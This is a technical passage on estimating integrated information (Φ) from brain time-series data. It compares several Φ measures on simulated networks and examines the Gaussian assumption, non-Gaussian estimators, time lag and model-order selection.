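The individual atoms are less trustworthy. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), whose *DIPHINE* method estimates ΦID without assuming Gaussian data, point out that the MMI version can produce negative atoms. For the two disconnected nodes that keep 0.8 of their previous values, Φ_R is correctly zero, but the MMI rule assigns 1.022 nats to Syn→Syn, the information that is synergistic in both past and future, and 0.511 nats each to Red→Syn and Syn→Red. Four other atoms of −0.511 nats each cancel these amounts. Reporting Syn→Syn alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the two nodes have strong collective behaviour.

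Researchers also disagree about whether synergy is the right thing to measure. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, proposes four new measures for systems with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. The paper's examples are relevant to choosing between time-series measures, although the new measures are not themselves time-series measures. In the earlier example of two on-off units that copy each other's previous state, the 2008 definition and the cause half of the IIT 4.0 measure both give 2 bits. Griffith's synergy-based measure gives zero, because each bit comes from a single unit and never combines with the other. Griffith argues that two brain hemispheres that merely copied their states back and forth would not share a single experience.

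On this view, transferring information is not integrating it. Whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ_G and causal density all count transfer, so a reader who accepts Griffith's argument should reject them as measures of integration, while one who agrees with IIT 4.0 about the copying pair should reject synergy instead. A drawback of Griffith's own proposal is that the version closest to IIT 4.0 was zero for every example system in the paper. That version takes the smaller of a cause value and an effect value, so Griffith compared only the cause values.

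Griffith's calculations also cast doubt on using the upper bound to test whether a measure is faithful to the theory. In one two-unit system, the cause half of the 2014 IIT measure averages 2.207 bits, although two on-off units can hold at most 2 bits. Griffith treats this as a fault in IIT's measures, but even if that is correct, respecting the bound does not bring a time-series measure closer to the current theory.

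### Six measures on the same networks

The most thorough comparison so far is the 2018 study by Mediano and colleagues, which applied six measures to simulated VAR networks of order 1 at a lag of one step. They calculated the covariances from the network equations, which avoided sampling error, and for each measure took the lowest value over all divisions of the network into two equal halves. Differences between the measures' results therefore come only from their definitions.

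The study began with the two-node model from the previous section and varied the noise correlation c. Working through the formulas with all weights at 0.4 gives these values in nats:

| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged information | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.086 | −0.203 | −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction Φ̃ | 0.211 | 0.277 | 0.861 |
| Φ_G | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
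| ψ (MMI) | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Φ* | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| Revised Φ_R (MMI) | 0.298 | 0.154 | 0.032 |

As c approaches 1, stochastic interaction grows without limit, Φ_G stays the same, and ψ, Φ* and causal density fall towards zero. The measures respond more similarly to changes in connection strength. When Mediano and colleagues raised the weights towards 0.5, every measure except whole-minus-sum Φ increased.

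They argue that a good measure should go to zero as the noise becomes perfectly correlated, since the whole then consists of copies of its parts. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure *dynamical complexity*, which they describe as a combination of integration and segregation, where the system acts as one while its parts keep some independence. The argument is less convincing against Φ_G, which was designed to measure influence through connections and exclude shared noise, because the connections between the nodes are just as strong at c = 0.9 as at c = 0.

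Next they tested the measures on an eight-node network that Barrett and Seth had evolved by computer to have a high Φ. Φ* and causal density again fell as the noise correlation rose, but less steeply than with two nodes. ψ, which had fallen towards zero before, now rose slightly, as did Φ_G. Whole-minus-sum Φ no longer took negative values.

#### Six network shapes

The third test compared six shapes of eight-node network with independent noise:

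- A: every node connects to every other node.
- B: a network with equal weights, optimised for high Φ.
- C: a network with varying weights, also optimised for high Φ.
- D: a two-way ring.
- E: a "small-world" network, made by adding two long-range connections to a two-way ring.
- F: a one-way ring.

Mediano and colleagues made the networks comparable by scaling the weights of each to give a spectral radius of 0.9. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the weight matrix, and it determines how slowly the longest-lasting disturbance dies away. The rankings, from highest to lowest, were as follows.

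| Measure | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Lagged information, Φ_G, ψ | F C D E B A |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ* | F C B E D A |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | C F B D E A |
| Average correlation between nodes | C B A E D F |
| Small-world index | C E B A D F |

All six measures put the fully connected network last and the one-way ring first or second. Much of this agreement, which Mediano and colleagues call "initially encouraging" for use on real data, probably comes from the scaling. In the one-way ring, disturbances of every pattern last equally long, and the total lagged information is 6.64 nats. In the fully connected network, only the pattern in which all nodes rise and fall together lasts, and the total is 0.89 nats. The two-way ring falls between them at 2.70 nats. Ranking the networks by total lagged information alone gives nearly the same order as the six measures, and exactly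 the same order as Φ_G and ψ.

The flaw in the Gaussian ψ also affects larger networks. For the eight-node one-way ring, ψ is 3.32 nats. Rewiring the ring into two separate four-node rings with the same weights leaves ψ unchanged, whereas whole-minus-sum Φ and Φ_G both drop from 1.66 nats to zero. The ring's high rank under ψ is therefore not evidence that ψ detects integration across the ring.

The scaling can also change how a single measure ranks the networks. At a spectral radius of 0.5, which Barrett and Seth had used, the two optimised networks have the highest whole-minus-sum Φ, but at 0.9 the plain one-way ring has a higher value than both.

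Mediano and colleagues also compared the rankings with the small-world index, which is high when a network has tight local clusters and short paths between distant nodes. They report a rank correlation of about −0.4 for lagged information, Φ_G, Φ* and ψ, and conclude that the more complex networks integrate less information. But the correlations calculated from their printed rankings are −0.2 for lagged information, Φ_G and ψ, and 0.03 for Φ*. With only six networks, even a correlation of −0.4 could easily arise by chance. It is safer to conclude that none of these measures follows the small-world index closely.

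#### Random networks

Mediano and colleagues also generated random networks in which each possible connection was present with a given probability, the density. They averaged the results over 50 networks for each combination of density and noise correlation, again with a spectral radius of 0.9. Φ_G rose with density throughout, but all the other integration measures were highest at an intermediate density. Fixing the spectral radius also contributes to this peak, because each connection gets weaker as more are added.

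The responses to noise correlation were less orderly. The following table puts them beside the results from the earlier networks.

| Measure | Two nodes | Evolved eight-node network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Falls below zero | Stays positive | Falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit | Rises without limit | Rises |
| Φ_G | Unchanged | Rises slightly | Rises |
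| ψ (MMI) | Falls to zero | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Φ* | Falls to zero | Falls | Rises |
| Causal density | Falls to zero | Falls | Falls |

The same change can raise Φ* or ψ in one kind of network and lower it in another. For example, shared noise lowers Φ* in the two-node model but raises it in a typical random network.

Mediano and colleagues also plotted each measure against the average correlation between nodes. They expected a measure of dynamical complexity to peak at intermediate correlation, where nodes are neither independent nor synchronised, but noted that such a peak is not sufficient proof that a measure captures complexity. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density peaked there, while stochastic interaction mostly rose with correlation and whole-minus-sum Φ mostly fell.

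From these tests, they recommend further work on ψ, Φ* and causal density, and describe whole-minus-sum Φ as erratic. Causal density has the most consistent support because it fell as noise correlation rose in all three settings, but it misses information that exists only in the joint state of several nodes. Support for Φ* is weaker because its behaviour reversed in random networks. The Gaussian ψ should not be used as a measure of integration until someone replaces the MMI rule with one that gives zero for disconnected parts. The study covers only linear Gaussian networks of up to eight nodes, so its results cannot show which measure would work best on a brain.

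Even with perfect recordings and correct calculations, the measures can disagree about whether integration has risen or fallen. Suppose a drug left the connections between two brain regions unchanged but raised the correlation of their noise from 0 to 0.5, as in the two-node table. A laboratory using stochastic interaction would report that integration had risen by about 31%, one using Φ_G would report no change, and one using Φ* would report a fall of about 76%.

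## The Gaussian assumption and how it is checked

The tables in the previous section used Gaussian formulas on Gaussian networks, so the formulas gave the exact values of the measures. We don't know beforehand whether recorded data are Gaussian. If they aren't, the formulas can give values far from the information the measures are supposed to quantify.

### What has to be Gaussian

The Gaussian assumption requires the past and present states to be jointly Gaussian. For n channels, this means that the n voltages at time t−τ and the n voltages at time t together follow a 2n-dimensional Gaussian distribution. This is a stronger condition than each channel being Gaussian on its own, or all channels being jointly Gaussian at a single moment.

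If the whole list is jointly Gaussian, S and L determine the mutual information, because they contain every covariance in the list and the means have no effect. The past state given the present state is also Gaussian, and its covariance is P whatever the present state is, so the determinant of P is enough to measure the remaining uncertainty. Any subset of the list is also jointly Gaussian, so the same reasoning applies to every part of every partition.

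Without the Gaussian assumption, covariances do not determine mutual information. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* (2026) states this as a formal proposition for two variables: many continuous distributions have the same correlation ρ but different mutual information, which equals −½ log(1 − ρ²) if the pair is jointly Gaussian.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the true mutual information. It cannot overestimate it if the channels in one of the two states are jointly Gaussian. Knowing the other state then leaves at most as much uncertainty as the best linear prediction does, and the prediction error has at most the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance. If neither state is Gaussian, the formula can be too high. Suppose a signal stays close to either +1 or −1, rarely switches, and has a little measurement noise. If its correlation across the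 lag is 0.99, the formula gives 1.96 nats, but the signal passes on at most one bit (0.693 nats).

### A system that looks Gaussian

In the following two-channel system, the covariance formula misses everything. Each value is a magnitude multiplied by a sign. The magnitudes are the absolute values of fresh draws from a standard normal distribution, so they carry no information from one step to the next. The signs follow two rules:

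- The next sign of channel 1 is the product of both present signs, so it is positive if they agree and negative if they differ.
- The next sign of channel 2 is random.

The present signs of both channels together determine the next sign of channel 1, so the whole system carries log 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about its future. Channel 1 alone carries no information about its own future, because the sign of channel 2 is equally likely to preserve or flip channel 1's sign. Channel 2 alone carries no information about its own future either. Whole-minus-sum Φ is therefore 0.693 nats.

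The covariance estimate is zero. Any two of the four values involved (both channels, now and one step later) are independent, so every entry of L is zero and no linear prediction is possible. The Gaussian formulas for the other five measures also give zero, because they use only S and L.

The usual checks would miss this irregularity, because each channel alone is a series of independent normal draws and the two channels at any one moment are jointly Gaussian. The irregularity appears only in sets of three values. The product of the two present values and channel 1's next value is never negative and averages about 0.51. For jointly Gaussian data with a mean of zero, it would average zero.

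No brain region is likely to work exactly like this, and most real signals have some linear dependence that the formula can detect. But the system is relevant because all of its information is in the combination of the channels, which is the kind of information Φ is supposed to detect.

### The exponential-noise test

Barrett and Seth used a simulation to argue that Φ_AR, the Gaussian formula applied to data of any distribution, is useful for non-Gaussian data. They reran their eight-unit networks with exponentially distributed noise (mean and variance of 1) because the combined activity of many spiking neurons is often exponentially distributed. They simulated 10 recordings of 3,000 points for each network. The units' values were far from Gaussian, yet in every network Φ_AR was approximately equal to its value with Gaussian noise.

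The Gaussian and exponential networks have the same exact Φ_AR, so only sampling error could have made their results differ. The Lyapunov equation, S = A S Aᵀ + N, depends on the noise only through its covariance matrix N. Barrett and Seth replaced independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 by independent exponential noise with a variance of 1, which left N unchanged, and therefore also S, L and the exact Φ_AR. The test shows that 3,000 points give a stable estimate when the noise is heavily skewed. It cannot show how close Φ_AR is to whole-minus-sum Φ in the exponential networks, because Barrett and Seth did not calculate whole-minus-sum Φ for them.

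A smaller network allows the comparison. Let node 2 drive node 1 with a weight of 0.25, the same weight as in most of their networks:

x₁(t) = 0.25 x₂(t−1) + ε₁(t)

x₂(t) = ε₂(t)

Neither node carries information about its own past, so Φ is the information that node 2 provides about the next state of node 1. With Gaussian noise, Φ is ½ log(1 + 0.25²) = 0.030 nats. With exponential noise of the same variance, Φ is 0.158 nats, which is the entropy of x₁ (1.158 nats) minus the entropy of the noise (1 nat). Φ_AR is 0.030 nats in both cases, less than a fifth of the true value when the noise is exponential.

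The difference arises because exponential noise is never negative, so x₁ can't be smaller than a quarter of the earlier x₂. A low x₁ therefore puts a strict upper limit on the earlier x₂, but linear regression can't use this limit.

Jian, Kang and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for communication channels with added noise in *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions*. A channel with non-Gaussian noise can carry information at a higher rate than one with Gaussian noise of the same variance, and a method that uses only the variance can't detect this difference.

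### Checking a recording

The simplest check is a histogram of each channel. A quantile plot is more sensitive, particularly in the tails. It plots the sorted values against those expected from a normal distribution, so Gaussian data fall on a straight line. Tests such as Shapiro–Wilk and Jarque–Bera give a p-value, the probability of a departure from normality at least as large as the one observed if the data were Gaussian. Mardia's test does the same for several channels together, using multivariate versions of skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails).

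The choice of numbers to test matters most. For the sign system, the results would be as follows, apart from occasional false alarms.

| Check | Reveals the problem? |
|---|---|
| Histogram, quantile plot or normality test of each channel | No |
| Multivariate test of both channels at one moment | No |
| Multivariate test of one channel's past and present | No |
| Normality test of the residuals of a VAR model | No |
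| Multivariate test of both channels' past and present together | Yes |
| Comparison with a nonlinear estimate of mutual information | Yes |

A few hundred samples would be enough for Mardia's skewness test to reject the Gaussian assumption for the sign system, if the test were applied to both channels at both times together. The test needs more data when there are more channels. Eight channels at two times give 16 variables, whose multivariate skewness combines 816 distinct third-order averages.

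#### Residuals

Non-Gaussianity is often easier to see in the residuals of a VAR model, which are the errors left after it predicts each sample from earlier ones, than in the signal itself. A signal with memory is a weighted sum of many past noise values, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution even if the noise is not Gaussian. For instance, if a channel keeps 0.9 of its previous value and receives exponential noise, the noise has a skewness of 2 but the signal has a skewness of only 0.61. Jian and colleagues examined data from several recording methods and species and found that both signals and residuals were frequently non-Gaussian.

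Gaussian residuals are not sufficient, because the residuals must also be independent of the past, not merely uncorrelated with it. In the sign system, the best VAR model has weights of zero, so the residuals are the original data and pass the test for Gaussianity. One way to check for independence is to test whether products or squares of past values help predict the residuals.

#### What p-values leave out

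Most normality tests assume independent samples, but EEG samples a few milliseconds apart are nearly identical. If each value in a Gaussian channel has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before it, as in a VAR model of order 1, the channel's measured skewness varies about 3.6 times as much from recording to recording as it would with independent samples. A skewness test designed to reject 5% of Gaussian recordings would therefore reject about 59% of them. An analyst can correct for this by simulating many recordings from a Gaussian VAR model fitted to the data and counting how often they depart from normality as much as the real one does.

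Another problem is that the result of a normality test depends on sample size. Eight minutes at 250 samples a second gives 120,000 samples. Even if these were independent, a channel with a skewness of 0.02 would fail the test with a p-value of about 0.005, although a skewness this small changes the channel's entropy by only about 0.00003 nats. In a short recording, a serious departure from a Gaussian distribution can go undetected. Users of Φ need to know how many nats the formula is wrong by, which the p-value does not measure.

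A failed Gaussianity test also does not identify the cause, which may be non-stationarity. If a channel is Gaussian throughout but its variance rises from 1 to 4 halfway through the recording, the pooled values have heavy tails, with a kurtosis of 4.1 instead of 3. A different estimator would not fix this problem.

#### Surrogate data

Surrogate data are artificial recordings that preserve some properties of the real one and randomise the rest. To test the Gaussian assumption, one can split every channel into sine waves, shift the waves by random amounts, and add them up again. If each frequency gets the same shift in every channel, the surrogates keep the covariances at all lags but lose nearly all other structure. One then applies a nonlinear estimator of mutual information to the real recording and to the surrogates. A clearly higher value for the real recording means that the covariances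 do not capture all of its mutual information.

Some surrogate comparisons do not test the Gaussian assumption. In *Information integration in large brain networks*, Toker and Sommer (2019) computed the Gaussian version of Φ_G for two macaques and compared each normalised value with those from 100 surrogate recordings. The real values were significantly higher. But this version of Φ_G depends only on covariances, so surrogates that preserved all of them would have given the same value as the data. The comparison therefore does not test whether the data were Gaussian, though it is evidence that the measured integration was not an artefact of the channels' separate properties.

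#### Two descriptions of brain data

In 2016, Toker and Sommer argued for Φ_AR partly because EEG and functional MRI (fMRI) data tend to be non-Gaussian. In 2019, they described their macaque recordings as approximately multivariate normal and therefore used the Gaussian formula for Φ_G.

The two statements do not have to conflict. The 2019 recordings came from electrodes placed directly on the cortex of awake, resting animals. Toker and Sommer used the first 50 seconds, removed slow trends and mains interference, and cut out segments with artefacts that affected several electrodes. Eye blinks, muscle activity and changes of state produce many of the extreme values in longer and less carefully cleaned recordings. Each dataset therefore needs its own check, because neither "EEG is non-Gaussian" nor "brain data are roughly normal" is a safe general rule.

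Finding that data are approximately normal also doesn't establish how much information the covariances miss. In the same 2019 paper, simulated networks of Rössler oscillators, whose equations are nonlinear, also produced approximately multivariate normal data when the coupling was weak. A good fit to a normal distribution is therefore weak evidence that the underlying dynamics are linear.

### How much linear models miss

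Most of the evidence on the Gaussian assumption in brain recordings comes from fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen over seconds, and much of it concerns dependence between regions at the same moment. This evidence is indirect because Φ requires dependence across a time lag.

Several studies find that linear methods capture most of the structure in brain recordings. *Linked by dynamics* (2017) summarises earlier work that found linear correlation sufficient for resting fMRI, because nonlinear measures added less than the ordinary variation within and between people. For EEG, it reports clear nonlinearity in epilepsy and some in healthy recordings. Even so, a linear measure based on the correlation matrix detected the same changes in multichannel EEG as a nonlinear measure. Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) conclude that linear models best describe macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics.

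Jin, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Is Pearson's correlation coefficient enough for functional connectivity in fMRI?*, compared ordinary correlation with multiscale graph correlation, which also responds to nonlinear dependence. In resting scans from 30 people, the two measures correlated at 0.83 across individual connections and 0.94 in the group average. No pair of regions had a very low ordinary correlation but a high multiscale graph correlation. This does not rule out dependence like that in the sign system, which a comparison of pairs would miss because it involves three values at once.

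Jin and colleagues also found signs of nonlinearity. Within a brain network, dependence was usually consistent across the full range of the data, but between networks it was often strongest within a limited part of that range, which a linear relationship would not produce. In three macaques, this pattern changed under deeper anaesthesia. Studies of consciousness compare people or animals when awake and when anaesthetised, so if covariances miss a larger share of the information in one state, estimated Φ could differ between the states even if true Φ did not. Zero-lag measurements from three animals are not enough to show that this happens, but they are a good reason to check the Gaussian assumption separately in each state.

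Other work gives nonlinearity a larger role. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, fitted models of hundreds of interacting brain regions to individual fMRI recordings and concluded that resting activity is a nonlinear system with attractors (states or cycles towards which activity tends to return), rather than noise around a single stable state. *Nonlinear functional network connectivity in resting functional magnetic resonance imaging data* argues that linear correlation could miss real relationships between regions. It also notes that the blood-flow response to neural activity is nonlinear and varies between people and brain regions, so some of the nonlinearity in fMRI may not come from neurons.

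*Nonparametric Maximum Entropy Estimation on Information Diagrams* (2016) sorted fMRI signals from the default mode network, a group of brain regions that are active at rest, into two or three levels. It calculated the share of the total dependence among the regions that pairwise relationships could account for. A model based on means and covariances accounted for all of the dependence with two levels and 90% with three. A model that allowed for nonlinear pairwise relationships accounted for 86% with two levels and 90% with three. The paper concludes that nonlinear relationships play an important role, but the figures also depend on the number of levels.

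Linear models are therefore a reasonable starting point for resting fMRI and probably for much healthy EEG. However, none of these studies measured the error in Φ itself, and a small percentage error in the whole's information can produce a large one in Φ. In the two-node network from earlier, the whole carries 0.511 nats and Φ is 0.086. If the formula underestimated the whole's information by 10% but was correct for the parts, Φ would fall by about 60%.

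### Estimators for non-Gaussian data

*Binning* sorts voltages into levels and counts how often each combination occurs. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and two levels divided at zero would recover the full 0.693 nats of the sign system. However, the possible combinations can far outnumber the samples. Eight channels with three levels each have 3^16 (about 43 million) combinations of past and present states, while an hour of EEG at 250 samples a second has 900,000 samples. Binning also discards differences within each level, so the result depends on where the boundaries are.

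*Gaussian copulas* separate the shape of each channel's distribution from the dependence between channels. The analyst ranks each channel's values, replaces them with the values of a normal distribution at the same ranks, and applies the usual covariance formula. This works because stretching or squeezing a channel's scale leaves mutual information unchanged, provided no two values merge. The method is fast and handles skewed or heavy-tailed channels well. Ashrafi and Soltanian-Zadeh (2022), in *Multivariate Gaussian Copula Mutual Information to Estimate Functional Connectivity*, used it on resting fMRI to compare whole regions without first averaging the signals inside each one. But the method assumes that the transformed channels are *jointly* Gaussian. The sign system's channels are already normal, so the transformation changes nothing and the estimate remains zero.

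Mediano and colleagues point to *nearest-neighbour estimators* for continuous data of arbitrary distribution. For each sample, the method measures the distance to its closest neighbours using the past and present states together. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance using the past alone or the present alone. If past and present are strongly dependent, these counts are small. The method can detect any kind of dependence, but it needs dense data, and samples become sparser as channels are added. This is a particular problem for Φ because the whole system has more channels than either part. Its estimate therefore has a different error, which does not cancel when the estimates for the parts are subtracted.

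#### DIPHINE

DIPHINE, which Galeano Muñoz and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise that was added to data. To do this well, the network must learn how the probability density of the data varies across possible values, and mutual information can be calculated from that. For a system in two parts, a single network estimates all nine mutual information terms needed for the sixteen ΦID atoms.

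The method did well in tests with known answers. With one channel in each part and 100,000 training samples from Gaussian VAR models, the average error was 0.010 to 0.012 nats per mutual information. The largest improvement came between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. In a further test with several channels in each part, Galeano Muñoz and colleagues varied the coupling strength and compared DIPHINE with other methods, including InfoNCE, which trains a network to tell real pairs of past and present states from random pairs. The average errors per mutual information, in nats, were:

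| Channels in each part | Nearest-neighbour | InfoNCE | DIPHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.073–0.119 | 0.012–0.015 | 0.017–0.022 |
| 5 | 0.221–0.328 | 0.018–0.024 | 0.027–0.042 |
| 10 | 1.145–1.754 | 0.097–0.171 | 0.068–0.109 |

DIPHINE was clearly more accurate than InfoNCE with ten channels in each part, but less accurate with three and five. With five channels, DIPHINE's reported errors on the atoms were 0.012 to 0.019 nats, compared with 0.007 to 0.010 for InfoNCE, although the paper says that DIPHINE moves ahead at that size.

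The non-Gaussian test was also easier than it sounds. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues took Gaussian data and reshaped each channel separately, once by stretching the tails and once by squeezing all values into the range from 0 to 1. This leaves the mutual informations unchanged, so the right answers are known. DIPHINE performed well with the stretched tails and less well with the squeezed values. But a Gaussian copula would undo both changes, so the test does not cover the cases that would require a neural network. Data like the sign system's would be a harder test, also with a known answer.

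Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also proved how errors pass from the mutual informations to the atoms under the minimum mutual information rule. Each atom is computed by adding or subtracting some of the nine estimates. The redundancy-to-redundancy atom uses only one. The synergy-to-synergy atom, which interests consciousness researchers most, is the hardest to estimate because it uses four or six, depending on the system, and no other atom uses more. The proof requires that no two of the mutual informations being compared are equal and that estimation errors do not change their order. If all nine estimates have independent errors of the same size, the error in the synergy-to-synergy atom is 2 to 2.4 times that of a single estimate. In the benchmark, with one channel in each part, the average error was also larger for synergy-to-synergy (0.018 to 0.036 nats) than for redundancy-to-redundancy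 (about 0.001 nats).

Whole-minus-sum Φ combines three mutual informations, so errors of 0.012 nats in each could add up to 0.036, which is over 40% of the two-node network's Φ of 0.086. DIPHINE handles one division into two parts at a time, so examining every such division of eight channels would mean training 127 networks. Recording 100,000 samples at 250 per second would take nearly seven minutes, and the brain would have to remain in the same state throughout.

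### Lower bounds on information do not bound Φ

Some estimators, including InfoNCE, are designed to approach mutual information from below. The covariance formula also gives a lower bound if the channels at one moment are jointly Gaussian. The resulting Φ can still be too low or too high, because it is the mutual information of the whole minus that of the parts, and underestimating the second term raises Φ.

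The estimate is too low for the sign system, but it can also be too high. Suppose two channels share a background state that is either loud or quiet and changes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. In the loud state, both channels take their magnitudes from the larger half of a normal distribution's magnitudes, and in the quiet state from the smaller half. The signs are random. EEG rhythms also grow and fade together across many electrodes, although less abruptly.

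Each channel follows a normal distribution overall and reveals the background state, so each carries 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats about its own past. The whole also carries only 0.368 nats, because both channels reveal the same state. Subtracting the two parts from the whole gives a true Φ of −0.368 nats. The Gaussian formula gives zero for the whole, for each part and for Φ, because all the covariances between different values are zero. It therefore overestimates Φ by 0.368 nats, even though it underestimates all three mutual informations.

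A better estimator could even make the estimate of Φ worse. Suppose it found all the information in the whole but still none in the parts. One of its three estimates would be exactly right and the other two no less accurate than before, but Φ would come out as +0.368, twice as far from the true value as the covariance formula's zero. Showing that Φ is at least a certain size requires a lower bound for the information in the whole and upper bounds for the information in the parts.

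## Stationarity, time lag and model order

Even for Gaussian data, Φ depends on how the analyst treats time. The lag, τ, and the model order, p, are easy to confuse because both count steps into the past. The lag is the number of steps between the past and present states being compared. The model order is the number of past steps a fitted VAR model uses to predict the next sample. An analyst can measure Φ at a lag of one step using a VAR model of order 10, or at a lag of ten steps without fitting a VAR model.

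### How Φ changes with the lag

Take the two-node system with weights of 0.4 and independent noise, and delay its connections so that each node responds to the state two steps earlier:

x(t) = A x(t−2) + ε(t).

The odd-numbered and even-numbered samples now form two independent copies of the original system. The state one step back therefore carries no information about the present, so Φ at τ = 1 is zero even though the connections are as strong as before. At τ = 2, Φ is 0.086 nats, the same as in the original system at τ = 1.

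Barrett and Seth calculated Φ for a less extreme case, an eight-unit system with a model order of 3. A two-way ring acted one step back, and two networks evolved for high Φ acted two and three steps back. The system's Φ peaked at τ = 2. This is plausible because the network acting two steps back also had the highest Φ of the three when each ran alone (0.297 nats, against 0.250 and 0.128 for the other two).

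When connections act after a single step, Φ can fall much faster than the information does as the lag increases. In the original two-node system, the whole system's past carries 0.511 nats about its present at a lag of one step, 0.263 at two and 0.152 at three, while Φ falls from 0.086 to 0.013 and then to −0.001. During the extra steps, noise that entered one node spreads to both, which has the same effect as correlated noise. At a lag of two steps, the system behaves like one with weights of 0.32 and a noise correlation of 0.24.

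Oizumi and colleagues varied the lag from 1 to 500 milliseconds in recordings from electrodes on the cortex of an awake monkey. The information carried by the whole system fell steadily as the lag grew. Φ* peaked at about 20 milliseconds, while whole-minus-sum Φ was negative at short lags. A laboratory that used a lag of one sample could therefore get a negative value mainly because its sampling rate was high.

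There is no agreed rule for choosing the lag τ. *The ambiguous feeling between "mine" and "not-mine" measured by integrated information theory* analysed seven physiological signals from 22 people, tried lags of up to one second, and chose 0.2 seconds because average Φ was highest there. This is a reasonable way to find the timescale of an interaction, but the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large, and a lag that suits one condition may not suit another. It is safer to choose the lag on separate data or report Φ across a range of lags, and to give the lag in milliseconds rather than samples.

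### When the model order matters

If S and L come directly from the recording at a single lag, model order has no effect on Φ, because the calculation involves no model. The order matters in two other situations.

When the covariances come from a VAR model of order p fitted by least squares, Φ is practically the same as in the direct calculation at lags up to p, but at longer lags the model extrapolates. For example, a model of order 1 fitted to the delayed two-node system has weights of zero, apart from sampling error, so it implies that Φ is zero at every lag. The correct value at τ = 2 is 0.086, which a model of order 2 recovers.

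The other case is when Φ is defined over a longer past. Barrett and Seth suggested a version based on the information between the system's present state and its whole past trajectory. Under that definition, each part may also use its own whole past, which makes a large difference even in the original two-node system.

The system as a whole is Markovian, so its older states add no information beyond its most recent one, and it still carries 0.511 nats. A single node's older values do help predict its present value, because node 1's state two steps ago influenced node 2 one step ago, which influences node 1 now. An observer of both nodes already knows node 2's state one step ago, but an observer of node 1 alone has to infer it from node 1's history.

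To find out how much this helps, subtract 0.8 x₁(t−1) from x₁(t). What remains is

ε₁(t) − 0.4 ε₁(t−1) + 0.4 ε₂(t−1),

which has a variance of 1.32 and a covariance of −0.4 with its own previous value. A process of the form η(t) − 0.338 η(t−1), where η is fresh noise with a variance of 1.185, has the same variance and covariance. So 1.185 is the smallest error variance that anyone can achieve by predicting node 1 from its own past. The node's variance is 1.889, and it therefore carries ½ log(1.889/1.185) = 0.233 nats, compared with 0.212 from one past value. Φ falls from 0.086 to 0.511 − 2 × 0.233 = 0.045 nats.

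Nearly half of the original Φ was therefore information available from each node's own older values. The choice of how much of the past to include can also change the sign of Φ. With all four weights at 0.43, Φ is 0.046 nats using one past state and −0.014 nats using the whole past.

The leftover term in this calculation, a weighted sum of recent noise values, is called a *moving-average part*. A process with both autoregressive terms and a moving-average part is an ARMA process (VARMA with several channels). Barnett and Seth (2015) point out in *Granger causality for state space models* that part of an autoregressive system is generally an ARMA process, and that an exact autoregressive description of it needs infinitely many past steps. (This is Lionel Barnett, not the Adam Barrett of the 2011 paper.) *A Framework for the Time- and Frequency-Domain Assessment of High-Order Interactions*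 (2022) likewise describes the order of such a reduced model as typically infinite.

A common mistake is to use order 1 for the parts after correctly finding that the whole system has order 1. When Φ is meant to cover the whole past, this gives 0.086 instead of 0.045. Using two past steps for the parts gives 0.049, and using three is nearly exact, but a system with longer-lasting activity could need many more.

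### Choosing the order

Analysts usually fit models of several orders and choose the one with the lowest *information criterion*. Each of the three common criteria is the log determinant of the prediction errors' covariance matrix, which falls as the model fits better, plus a penalty for each weight. With n samples, the penalty per weight is 2/n for the Akaike criterion (AIC), 2 log log n / n for Hannan–Quinn (HQ), and log n / n for the Bayesian criterion (BIC).

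With eight channels, each additional step adds 64 weights. For a recording of 10,000 samples, the extra step must improve prediction by more than 0.006 nats to be included under AIC, 0.014 under HQ and 0.029 under BIC. Selecting by BIC therefore leaves out a step that improves prediction by 0.02 nats, although a difference that large matters when Φ itself is below 0.1.

Hellstern and Shojaie (2025) report in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* that HQ and BIC find the true order given enough data, but do poorly in small samples with moderately many channels. AIC tends to choose too high an order for systems with few channels, and more data do not fix this. In their simulations of a single channel with a true order of 2, AIC was right about 60% of the time with 2,000 samples and hardly improved with 5,000. For ten channels with a true order of 3,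 it was nearly always right with 2,000 or more samples.

Their alternative, the mean square information criterion (MIC), is based on L(p), the average squared prediction error summed over channels for a model of order p. They prove that for a true VAR process L(p) falls until p reaches the true order and is flat after that. MIC chooses the p that minimises L(p) + λp, where λ must be large enough to outweigh random fluctuations in the flat stretch but small enough not to hide a real drop. To set λ, the method fits one more model at twice the highest order considered and compares its error with that of the model at the highest order. Any difference should be mostly due to chance, and λ is the difference per unit of order multiplied by √(n / (k² log n)), where k is the number of channels.

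In the simulations, MIC did better than the other criteria when the model was misspecified, but it has two limitations for estimating Φ. Its summed squared error, unlike the determinant, depends on each channel's units, so a channel with a large variance can dominate the choice of order unless the analyst standardises the channels first. More fundamentally, a part of a system usually has no finite order, so its error never levels off completely as the order increases. The chosen order therefore partly reflects the length of the recording. For a single node of the two-node system, BIC would typically choose two past steps with 1,000 samples, three with 2,000 and four only with more than 20,000.

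A model order that is too low leaves out real dependence on the past. *Modeling High Dimensional Multichannel Brain Signals* (Hu, Fortin and Ombao, 2017) warns that the model can then miss some of the peaks in a signal's frequency spectrum, which correspond to separate rhythms. The omission also distorts the remaining weights. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) explains that recent steps can absorb the effects of the omitted ones and create false connections, and that a real influence spread over many steps can become too weak to detect.

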